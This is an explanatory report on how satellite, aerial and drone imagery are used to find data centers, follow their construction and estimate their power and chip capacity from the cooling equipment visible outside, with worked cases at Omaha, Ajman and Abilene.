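# Observing data centers from above: cooling equipment, water use and waste heat

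## What leaves a computing facility and what can be seen from above

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest ones now serve artificial intelligence (AI) and draw hundreds of megawatts (MW), and several companies are building sites of a gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more. Servers do no mechanical work and send out only data, so practically all the electricity that enters a site leaves as heat. Removing that much heat takes machinery that usually stands outdoors, on the roof or beside the walls, where satellites, aircraft and drones can photograph it. Observers use the pictures to find data centers, estimate how much computing they could hold, and judge whether they are running.

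Much of the public work comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of large AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the database's coverage at 45% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. Hedge funds and commodity traders also observe data centers from above to learn when new ones come online, according to the space-industry newsletter Payload. Residents and regulators have used the same methods in Memphis, Tennessee. Photographs from a flight in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, a data center of the AI company xAI, when the available permits covered 15. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

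The Federation also recommends satellite images as one means of checking compliance with future international agreements on AI. This would require finding facilities that their owners had not reported, which is harder than counting known sites. However, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips in a building, their type and the power they draw are all hard to determine from an image. The Federation accepts that overhead cameras cannot see chips. The remaining dispute is over how much an analyst can infer from the equipment outside, which depends on the physics of heat.

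### From the chip to the outside air

A processor turns electricity into heat as it switches its transistors, and the finished calculation stores none of the energy. A little of the energy escapes in other forms. An informal post on NANOG, a mailing list for network engineers, estimates noise and vibration at perhaps 0.1 watt per server and the light sent into network fibers at under 0.01 watt. A server draws hundreds or thousands of watts. The estimates are rough guesses, but they would have to be a hundred times too low to matter to an observer. *Can an AI Chatbot Help Heat Your House?*, by Umland, Goetzler and colleagues, also treats nearly all the electricity that computing equipment uses as heat.

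IT power is the electrical power that servers and network equipment draw, excluding cooling and everything else in the building. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives a figure of more than 100 kilowatts for one rack, or cabinet, holding 72 Nvidia AI chips. At a site with 100 MW of IT power, fewer than a thousand such racks would draw all of it. Each rack takes up about half a square metre of floor, so together they would cover about 500 square metres, not counting the aisles between them.

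*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes three loops of fluid that carry heat out of a data center. In the first, coolant picks up heat as it flows through metal plates fixed to the processors. A heat exchanger passes this heat to a second loop, which carries water and serves the whole building. A chiller, which is a large refrigerator for water, then moves the heat into a third loop that carries it outdoors. Where the chips can tolerate warm coolant, the chiller and one of the loops are unnecessary. The plates do not catch all the heat, so a liquid-cooled hall still needs some air cooling. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), which adds liquid cooling to a building-simulation program, accounts for this by splitting each processor's heat between the coolant and the air of the room.

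The quantities explain why so much of this machinery ends up outside. The heat a fluid carries away equals its mass flow times its specific heat times the rise in its temperature:

Q = ṁ × c × ΔT

For water, c is about 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. If the water warms by 10 °C, carrying 100 MW takes about 2,400 kilograms a second, or 2.4 cubic metres. For air, c is about 1.0 and a cubic metre weighs only 1.2 kilograms, so carrying the same heat with the same temperature rise takes about 8,300 cubic metres a second, roughly 3,500 times the volume. Operators can move the heat through the building in pipes, but they need many large fans to release it into the atmosphere.

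### Power usage effectiveness

Chillers, pumps, fans, power converters and lights also use electricity, which turns into heat. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a facility uses divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, the site with 100 MW of IT power draws 120 MW and releases 120 MW of heat.

Published PUE values differ widely. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found an average of 1.52 across 644 responses from owners and operators, counting a small, old server building as heavily as a giant new one. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weights the same survey by capacity and gets 1.36. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, modelled liquid-cooled sites in 57 cities and got values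 at the low end, 1.07 to 1.08 under the best current practice. For the example site, that implies 7 or 8 MW of overhead, with about 2 MW going to power conversion, distribution and lighting and the rest to cooling.

These figures are annual averages. Operators must size the power supply and cooling plant for the hottest afternoon, so Epoch AI uses peak PUE, the same ratio calculated from power capacity. It assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence for a particular site.

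| PUE | Basis | Total facility power at 100 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07–1.08 | Best-practice liquid cooling, modelled (Zhang and colleagues) | 107–108 MW |
| 1.09 | Google's average in 2025 (Epoch AI) | 109 MW |
| 1.2 | Peak value assumed for the biggest cloud companies (Epoch AI) | 120 MW |
| 1.36 | Survey average weighted by capacity (Uptime Institute) | 136 MW |
| 1.4 | Peak value assumed for other owners (Epoch AI) | 140 MW |
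| 1.52 | Survey average per facility (Donnellan and colleagues) | 152 MW |

The lower half of this PUE range is the better guide for a new AI site. Donnellan and colleagues note that recent buildings routinely reach 1.3 or lower where the climate allows.

Designers also install more cooling than the expected load requires. Masanet allows about 34,000 tons of chilling for 100 MW of IT power, based on 284 tons per megawatt and a safety factor of 1.2. One ton of refrigeration is 3.517 kilowatts, so this is about 120 MW of cooling. Masanet also assumes a 10% loss in the power supply, but the printed figure seems to leave it out. Including it would raise the total to about 37,500 tons, or 132 MW. In either case, counting cooling machines from above gives the installed capacity, which includes a safety margin, and the heat on a given day may be well below it.

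### What stands outdoors

An air-cooled chiller combines refrigeration and heat rejection in one unit. Fans on top pull outside air across coils full of hot refrigerant, so from above the chiller appears as a rectangle with a grid of small fans. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI found rows of these chillers, with 24 fans per unit, along the buildings.

A dry cooler has fans and coils but no compressor, so it can only cool a liquid to a few degrees above the outside air temperature. Masanet calculates that with a gap of 5 °C, coolant that may enter the racks at 45 °C needs no refrigeration until the outside air passes 40 °C. Zhang and colleagues found that dry coolers would suffice for 99.5% of the year in every climate zone if the coolant could be as warm as 49 °C, and across 77% of the world's land area if it could be 45 °C. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips accept water at up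 to 45 °C, so more AI sites may come to rely on dry coolers. From above, they are hard to distinguish from air-cooled chillers, because both look like boxes with fans on top. Even experienced analysts confuse fan-topped equipment. Epoch AI, for example, first modelled the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers.

Cooling towers work by evaporation. Warm water falls through rising air, part of it evaporates, and the rest leaves the bottom cooler. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water systems, explains that dry equipment can cool only towards the dry-bulb temperature, the reading of an ordinary thermometer. Evaporation cools towards the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which is lower unless the air is saturated. That is why coolant at 33 °C was enough for evaporative equipment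 in every climate zone that Zhang and colleagues modelled, though the city of Abu Dhabi, taken alone, needed 34 °C.

As a rule, a cooling tower uses less electricity than dry cooling but more water. The rule holds less often when the coolant is warm. In the same model, dry cooling had the lower PUE in 75.6% of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature, although that count weights all coolant temperatures equally, including 50 °C, which few sites use.

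Cooling towers are the easiest cooling equipment to recognise because of their large fans. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The chillers that work with them are generally indoors. In cold weather, the moist air leaving a tower can condense into a white plume. Sites without towers may also use water, since some dry coolers spray it into the incoming air on hot days. This is possible even where the operator has announced a "closed loop" system.

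Once-through cooling has no fans to see from above, only an intake, a pump house and an outfall. The facility pumps water from a river, a lake or the sea, warms it and returns it, so it withdraws a lot of water but consumes hardly any on site. The method is less common than the others, but Masanet cites data centers on land that use seawater, as well as floating and underwater ones. In the United States, the Clean Water Act regulates the discharge of hot water.

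Some sites use more than one type of cooling. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* mentions a large data center with dry coolers for its AI servers and evaporatively assisted cooling for its other servers. Methods based on counting fans have trouble with the standard building of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as racks draw more power.

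### Ways of looking

How much of this an analyst can make out depends mostly on pixel size, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates has a planned footprint of 100,000 square metres, which would fill about a thousand 10-metre pixels. One of Google's 5.5-metre tower fans is too small to make out at that pixel size, but it spans eleven pixels at 50 centimetres. The fans on an air-cooled chiller are typically a little under a metre wide, so they span only about three pixels even at 30 centimetres.

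| Method | Pixel size | How often | Cloud and darkness | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (optical) | 10 m | Every 5 days at the equator | Needs clear sky and daylight | Free |
| Commercial optical satellites | 30–50 cm | About daily, on order | Needs clear sky and daylight | $15 to several hundred dollars per km² |
| Radar satellites | About 5 × 20 m (free), under 1 m (commercial) | 6–12 days (free), on order (commercial) | Works through cloud and at night | Free to thousands of dollars an image |
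| Thermal infrared satellites | 100 m (Landsat), 3.5 m (HotSat-2) | 16 days per Landsat satellite, on order for HotSat-2 | Needs clear sky, works at night | Landsat free, HotSat-2 paid |
| Aircraft | 20 cm or finer | Whenever someone hires a flight | Needs a clear view below; daylight for photographs | Hundreds of dollars an hour and up |
| Drones | A few centimetres | At will, from nearby | Can fly below cloud; thermal cameras work at night | Hundreds to thousands of dollars for the craft |

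Sentinel-2 is a pair of European satellites that photograph the world's land surface systematically, without needing a request. They pass over every five days, at 10:30 in the morning, according to *Statut et Perspectives de la Mission Sentinel-2* (Gascon, 2025). Cloud considerably lengthens the interval between usable images, and the reference site eoPortal describes the mission's aim as a cloud-free product every 15 to 30 days over Europe and Africa. From early 2025 the operators also kept a third satellite working temporarily, according to EU Space. At a resolution of 10 metres, the images can show when land was cleared and when roofs went up.

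An analyst has to buy sharper images to identify equipment. The Federation of American Scientists sets a minimum resolution of 50 centimetres for recognising a site's main features, and both it and Epoch AI recommend about 30 centimetres or better for seeing the fans on chillers. The Abilene site covers 3.5 square kilometres, so an image of it might cost between $50 and $1,000 at the quoted rates. But the Federation reports prices of hundreds to several thousand dollars an image, presumably because vendors set a minimum area for each order. Old images are easier to get than new ones, which suits studying construction better than studying daily operation.

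Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes. They are useful over cloudy regions because microwaves pass through clouds that block optical satellites' view. Steel frames and new buildings also return strong echoes. Public work on data centers has made little use of radar, and the Federation lists it only as a subject for future research.

Thermal infrared cameras record heat, which radar and ordinary photographs do not, by detecting the radiation that surfaces emit because of their temperature. The British company SatVu sells the sharpest thermal images on the open market, though its promotional claims need some care. SatVu (2025) released an image of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, with the cooling systems and substations pointed out. It was taken by HotSat-1, whose camera had since failed. HotSat-2 launched on 30 March 2026, and the World Meteorological Organization's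 *Satellite* entry lists it as operational and as the second of a planned seven. UP42's *SatVu*, a marketplace listing, offers images "daily worldwide". With so few satellites in orbit, this is better read as the ability to order an image on any day than as a daily image of every site. ADS's *SatVu releases first light imagery from HotSat-2*, an announcement carried by a British trade association, describes thermal data as the only kind that can settle whether a site is operating. How well the images support that claim depends on physics as much as on pixel size.

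Aircraft and drones give the finest detail and can photograph a building from the side. The flight over Colossus produced oblique photographs that show individual turbines. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to determine when a data center started up and exactly which cooling machines it has. Aircraft and drones both need lawful access to the airspace, and a drone also needs an operator near the site. This is usually feasible in Tennessee or Texas, but outside observers have only satellites where a government wants to keep a facility hidden.

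## Finding a site and following its construction

Most searches for a data center begin with written sources. Epoch AI takes its leads from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other organisations' databases. It turns to satellite images once a lead gives a rough location, such as a city or county. Leads can be hard to get even in the United States. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* points out that the country has no public queue of planned data centers to download, and that developers often work for as long as possible through opaque holding companies, such as Meta's Wildcat LLC.

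### From a county to a building

Epoch AI's search of Madison County, Mississippi, started from a report that Amazon had data centers there. Its analysts scanned a large part of the county in Google Earth, noticed a wide area of freshly cleared land, and zoomed in to find buildings that could have been data centers. Using a sharper image, they compared the buildings with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, and they matched. Amazon has a standard design, so a confirmed building helps analysts recognise others.

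Google Earth's images can be a year or more out of date, and a site can go from bare earth to finished roofs in a year. Sentinel-2 images are coarser but current, so they are better for spotting new clearings. The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), an American advocacy group, ran a webinar on monitoring data centers with Sentinel-2 composites, which merge several images of the same place.

A computer can pick out cleared land because leaves reflect far more near-infrared light than red light, while bare soil reflects the two more evenly. The usual measure is the normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI):

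NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

A green field that reflects 50% of near-infrared light and 5% of red light has a normalized difference vegetation index (NDVI) of 0.82, while bare soil that reflects 30% and 20% has an NDVI of 0.2. *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, a self-published analysis by Janosov, applied the index to the 42 largest data centers in the country, controlling for the season so that winter browning would not be mistaken for land clearing. The method would work poorly where a data center replaces desert or industrial land, which has little vegetation to lose.

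Once buildings stand on the cleared land, the analyst needs a sharper image. *Very Early MVPs of AI OSINT*, an informal May 2025 write-up on open-source intelligence (research from public sources), describes buying such an image of the Stargate site in Abilene. The site covers only 3.5 square kilometres, but the minimum order was 25, at $8 per square kilometre, so the image cost $200. It arrived in an hour and a half, and the newest one available was from 12 April. Features in the image matched those in public videos of the site, which confirmed the location.

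If Epoch AI cannot find the building in the images, it uses AI tools to search for a permit that gives the address. Even an address may not identify the right building. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) describes a check of vendors' address records against overhead images. An address could belong to a different building on the same campus, and the images were sometimes older than the buildings.

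### Telling a data center from its look-alikes

From above, a data hall looks like many warehouses and factories, a large building with a flat, pale roof. Epoch AI distinguishes data centers by their combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation.

In some images the fans on the cooling equipment appear only as dark holes. Backup generators, most of them diesel, are narrow boxes in evenly spaced rows beside the building. They have no visible fans, which is how the Federation of American Scientists distinguishes them from chillers. A substation in the United States is typically an open grey lot with transformers and thin steel frames. In China, and in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, it may be inside its own building, and the cables leading out may be the only sign of it.

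None of these features is rare by itself. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, cites a federal survey in which 43% of American commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use air-cooled chillers. Hospitals also keep backup generators, and a large factory may have its own substation. A plain warehouse is easier to rule out, because an image shows only trucks and loading areas around its edges.

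Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest sites to distinguish from data centers, because they are also buildings full of processors that run day and night. The mine at Rockdale, Texas, uses 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a government count of 137 mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. Backup generators may be the best way to tell a data center from a mine, since a mine loses only some income in a power cut and has less reason to buy generators. However, Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak power, so this clue may be becoming less reliable.

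Real data centers can also lack one of the features. Amazon's standard building, for example, has no obvious outdoor cooling. An analyst can also mistakenly assume that a substation supplies a data center when it serves the factory next door.

### The stages of construction

The Federation divides construction into eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of the cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning. Seeing the steel framing or the cooling equipment requires sharper images than Sentinel-2 provides. The foundations are visible only briefly, but the Federation thinks an image of them could show how many rows of racks the builders plan, something the roof later hides.

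Construction takes long enough for satellites to observe most of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the sites it tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW, including projections for unfinished sites. Sentinel-2 passes overhead about 73 times a year. Even if clouds spoiled nine passes in ten, about seven usable images of the fastest project would remain.

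Commissioning is the hardest stage to see, because a finished building looks much the same before and after its servers start. Epoch AI looks for colored fringes on the cooling fans. These appear when the blades are turning, because many satellite cameras record red, green and blue light at slightly different moments and so capture each blade in a different place in each color. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats fringes on many fans, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are running. The cars add little, since the Federation notes that they show only that staff are probably on site. In *Meta Huntsville*, only a few fans have fringes, and construction equipment and unfinished ground surround the next building. Epoch AI concluded that the site was in its final phase of construction and credited it with no working capacity.

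### The Ajman data center

The Federation used this sequence to check announcements by Khazna Data Centers, which is building the data center at Ajman. Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each.

| Date | Khazna's announcement | Visible in the images |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | None | Two fenced construction yards and temporary storage units |
| 14–15 October 2024 | Work had "broken ground", and the site would operate by the third quarter of 2025 | The outline of the site and a dark line, which a November image showed to be a road |
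| 3 April 2025 | None | Incomplete foundations, with bare ground to the east |
| 21 April 2025 | "Steel structures" complete, first phase due in December 2026 | No image from this day |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | None | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, going down over a dark base layer |
| 22 August 2025 | None | Steel nearing completion, with the eastern end still exposed |
| 13 November 2025 | None | Significant progress on the roof |

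The October 2024 announcement was accurate about the start of work, but the April 2025 claim about the steel does not fit the images. The 3 April image alone does not refute the claim, because the builders had 18 more days before the announcement. Later images show that the frame was still unfinished in August. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but if it meant the frame, the announcement was at least four months early.

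The images also showed that the first opening date was unrealistic. The site was still getting its roof in November 2025, after the promised quarter had ended. Free Sentinel-2 images were enough to check the start of work and the roof, but the Federation needed sharper images to check the steel.

Some announced projects show no activity. SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring of construction, checked a planned $25 billion campus in Shackelford County, Texas, in August 2025. The developer had promised 1.4 GW for the second half of 2026, but SynMax had not detected any land clearing.

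### Searching without a tip

An image from May 2024 shows the Ajman site as two fenced yards near a power station, beside a housing development. Without a tip, an analyst could not have known from the image that a data center would be built there. The Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers without other leads, because even very large ones may look too generic. *Very Early MVPs of AI OSINT* gives the same assessment after the Abilene test and recommends using images mainly to confirm clues from other sources.

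However, while looking for Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft sites it had not known about. Its analysts were already searching a likely area, so this is weak evidence that a search of a whole country would find unknown sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten report a more direct test by Joshua Clymer, who built a data center classifier in 2025. It found every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The classifier was not tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW threshold for reliable detection rests on this single analysis. They equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses computing capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance.

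Their physical argument for the threshold is that a 10 MW computing facility fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs a bank of cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which is unusual for such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square metres or less have a cooling tower, but that would still be 30,000 out of a million buildings. A site can also avoid cooling towers by using air-cooled chillers, as Abilene does on a far larger scale. At 1 MW, air-cooled chillers are the normal choice and look like those of a hospital. At 0.1 MW, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

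Epoch AI's database shows roughly how much a search that starts from tips can find. In November 2025 it covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 15% of the capacity that customers worldwide had received. Its estimated share for November 2026 is 45%, based on comparing the capacity at known sites with the total implied by chip sales. The confidence interval is 30% to 78%, so between 22% and 70% of the world's capacity could be at sites outside the database.

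Most of that capacity is probably not hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, concentrates on the United States and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. But it expects to miss obscure sites and warns that the many data centers under 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity. By Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion, a single site just under 100 MW could hold nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as the leading data centers had in mid-2024.

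An inspector can use sales records to find out who owns most AI chips, but not which buildings the chips are in. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

### Automated detection

A program could in principle examine every large building in a country to find data centers. Buskirk (2016) trained classifiers for this purpose in a thesis at South Dakota State University, *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*. The Federation still describes automated detection as mainly conceptual, because it would need a large set of training images and a reliable way to separate data centers from other industrial buildings. Clymer's classifier shows that a prototype is possible, but searching a whole country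 without an unmanageable number of false alarms is harder than finding the data centers in a sample.

Some of the components exist. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a set of tests for image-analysis programs, includes Sentinel-2 images of power substations, one of the three identifying features, from more than 27,000 locations. Earth Index, a tool from the nonprofit Earth Genome, lets a user mark an example, such as an airstrip, and searches for places that look similar. It covers 3.2 billion image tiles, according to Strong's *The entire planet is now searchable with Earth Index* (2025), and anyone can now use it, according to Mongabay's *A search engine for the planet opens to the public* (2026). Similarity search would work well for finding the sites of a company that repeats one design, as Amazon does, but less well for finding an unfamiliar design.

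Such methods have worked well for livestock farms, which offer many examples to learn from. In Earth Genome's *Finding 5 billion chickens with human-in-the-loop AI model tuning via Earth Index*, a model for finding these farms in North Carolina reached an accuracy of 0.98 on examples not used in its training. Its developer started with 15,655 samples and added 242 more to correct the model's mistakes. Data centers offer far fewer examples, and their designs vary from company to company. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide.

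Accuracy is also a poor measure when the target is rare. Suppose a country has 100,000 large buildings and 10 of them are hidden data centers. A program that labeled every building "not a data center" would be 99.99% accurate and find none of them. Now suppose a much better program detects 95% of the hidden sites and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other buildings.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
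|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data centers | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other large buildings | about 1,000 | about 98,990 | 99,990 |

The program would flag about 1,009 buildings, of which an average of 9.5 would be hidden data centers, or a little under 1%. Detecting every hidden data center would add only half a site on average. For half the flagged buildings to be hidden data centers, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

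A thousand leads may still be manageable. At $200 per image, sharper pictures of all of them would cost about $200,000, a small expense for a government. One analyst spending half an hour on each image could review them in about 500 hours. But many of the false alarms would be cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and factories with large cooling plants, and a sharper picture of the same fans might not show what the building is. The program would also flag known data centers, so the analyst would need a good list of them to remove first.

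Construction history could shorten the list. If only 5,000 of the 100,000 buildings were built in the past three years, and all the hidden sites were among them, the same program would raise about 50 false alarms instead of 1,000. But this would miss any site whose owner put the servers in an older building.

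## Estimating capacity from chillers and cooling towers

After identifying a data center, an analyst can estimate its power from the cooling equipment outside, because a site cannot run more servers than it can cool. Epoch AI has published the most detailed method for this. The result is the installed capacity, not the power the site draws on a given day.

### How the model works

The analyst first decides what kind of equipment the image shows, because Epoch AI uses one formula for air-cooled chillers and a different one for cooling towers. The next step is to count the units and the fans on each unit, and to measure the diameter of the fans and the floor space that a unit takes up. These numbers go into a regression, a statistical formula that Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The regression gives the cooling capacity of one unit, and two more formulas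 turn this into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant also has to remove. Suppose a site has 60 chillers of 2 MW each, for a total capacity of 120 MW. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives an IT power of 109 MW. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives a total facility power of 131 MW.

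Fans are a good guide to capacity because a fan's size limits how much air it can move. A fan 0.9 metres across that draws air at 8 metres a second moves about 5 cubic metres a second. If the air warms by 10 °C, removing 100 MW of heat takes 8,300 cubic metres of air a second, which would require about 1,600 fans, or 68 chillers with 24 fans each. If the air warmed by 20 °C instead, 34 chillers would be enough.

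The analyst usually does not know the equipment's operating point, meaning its combination of temperatures and flow rates. According to Epoch AI, product specifications suggest that the real capacity could be between half and twice the model's prediction, depending on the operating point.

Errors in measuring the fans add further uncertainty. The area a fan sweeps grows with the square of its diameter, so measuring a 5.5-metre fan one pixel too wide overstates the area by 19% with 50-centimetre pixels and by 11% with 30-centimetre pixels.

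### Google's buildings in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the model with the Google building in Omaha, whose seven towers have two 5.5-metre fans each. It gives the model's output as 210.5 MW of cooling and compares this with an air permit, which states a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The cooling industry counts 3 gallons per minute as one cooling-tower ton, which is 4.396 kilowatts of heat:

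144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4.396 kW = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, but they do not seem to describe the same equipment. The permit's flow of 144,480 gallons per minute is for two buildings. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environmental regulator, lists 14 towers, seven for each building. Each tower has two cells, or sections, and each of the 28 cells circulates up to 5,160 gallons per minute. The permit holder is Westwood Solutions LLC, which represents Google in Omaha, according to 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha*.

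| | Towers | Fans | Water flow (gallons per minute) | Cooling capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's example, one building | 7 | 14 | Not given | 210.5 MW |
| Permit, one building | 7 | 14 | 72,240 | 106 MW |
| Permit, both buildings | 14 | 28 | 144,480 | 212 MW |

Either the model's 210.5 MW covers both buildings, and Epoch AI attached it to a picture of one, or the model overestimates these towers by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) supports the first explanation, because it puts each building's IT power at 79 MW. The cooling overhead is then 1.33 if the 210.5 MW serves both buildings, but 2.66 if it serves only one, which would be far too high for a new Google building. Cleanview, a commercial database, lists the first building at 87 MW without giving a basis, and this figure also fits 106 MW of cooling better than 212 MW.

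However, the permit is the only source that Epoch AI lists for Omaha. If its analysts calculated the 79 MW from the permit, the figure does not show what the model would estimate from seven towers. The close match is therefore weaker evidence for the model than it appears. Epoch AI also cites the permit as the source for its estimate of 333 MW of IT power at another, similar Google site.

An overhead of 1.33 is still higher than expected. Epoch AI reasons that cooling capacity should lie between IT power and total facility power, so the overhead should be below 1.2, the peak PUE it normally assumes for Google. The choice of unit may explain the difference. A cooling-tower ton is 25% larger than a ton of refrigeration because the tower also has to release the heat from the chiller's compressor. Removing that allowance lowers the cooling capacity from 106 MW to 85 MW, or 1.07 times the IT power.

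Even the permit gives only the maximum flow of water, so the heat has to be calculated from how much the water cools in the tower. The industry's conversion assumes about 5.6 °C. The flow for both buildings is about 9.1 cubic metres a second, which carries 38 MW for every degree of cooling. The towers would therefore be releasing 153 MW if the water cooled by only 4 °C, and 267 MW if it cooled by 7 °C.

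Counting towers also helps analysts track a site's growth. In July 2024, the second Omaha building had three of its seven towers, enough for about 34 MW of IT power at the same ratio. Epoch AI assigned the building no capacity until November, when its surroundings looked finished. Epoch AI now expects two more buildings of 79 MW each after the third.

A newer permit may change those projections. The Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC*, a public notice from July 2026, proposes to allow 24 more two-cell towers. If they are the same size as the old ones and all serve the fourth and fifth buildings, each building would have 12 towers, enough to cool about 135 MW of IT power. If the third building shares them, the figure would be about 90 MW per building.

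### From megawatts to chips

Agreements and forecasts about AI are often concerned with computing capacity rather than power. Epoch AI converts one into the other in two steps:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = chip quantity × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking parts that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers IT equipment outside the AI servers. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined overhead of 1.74, which it takes from an Nvidia server. The 1.979 × 10¹⁵ in the second formula is the theoretical peak of one H100, in 8-bit operations per second.

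Suppose a building with 79 MW of IT power holds chips that draw 1,000 watts and perform 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Dividing 79 million watts by 1,000 × 1.74 gives about 45,400 chips. Each performs about as many operations per second as two H100s, so the building holds about 92,000 H100-equivalents.

Only the 79 MW figure comes from the image. Epoch AI usually has to infer the chip type from records of which company owns which chips, and it assumes chips enter service one quarter after their sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's own chips, TPUv6e and TPUv7. The Omaha site shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed chip type, because Epoch AI assigns the same power to all five buildings.

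| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The last building would add ten times as much computing as the first for the same power. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt would give 79,000 H100-equivalents for each building, about twice Epoch AI's figure for the first and a fifth of its figure for the last.

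The conversion also assumes that AI chips and their supporting equipment use all the IT power, but a cloud company can put ordinary servers in the same building. The ownership records can make the reasoning circular. Epoch AI worked out how many chips xAI owns by studying xAI's data centers, so it cannot use that number to estimate what those data centers contain. It uses only the ownership data that came from other sources.

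If a company discloses how many chips it has, the analyst can instead calculate IT power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip and the IT overhead of 1.14. Epoch AI trusts this estimate more than one based on cooling equipment, but can make it less often. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes an entry in which Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips were running, based on an image of connected turbines and earlier posts by Elon Musk, the head of xAI.

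At 72 chips and at least 100 kilowatts per rack, 110,000 chips would draw at least 153 MW, or 174 MW with the IT overhead. The disclosed number could instead refer to GB200 modules, which each combine two B200 chips, and 110,000 modules would need twice the power. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources who give such numbers usually mean single chips.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI describes its estimates as near-perfect in the two cases where it obtained a true cooling capacity, one of which appears to be Omaha. In other cases it had a reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of that value. If the model predicted 100 MW for such a site, the reference value would be between 85 and 130 MW.

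Errors will probably be larger than these at new sites, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly to fit the reference data. The maximum error was higher before this tuning, which also drew on theoretical considerations. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates, so matching them does not guarantee accuracy. A stricter test would use sites left out of the tuning.

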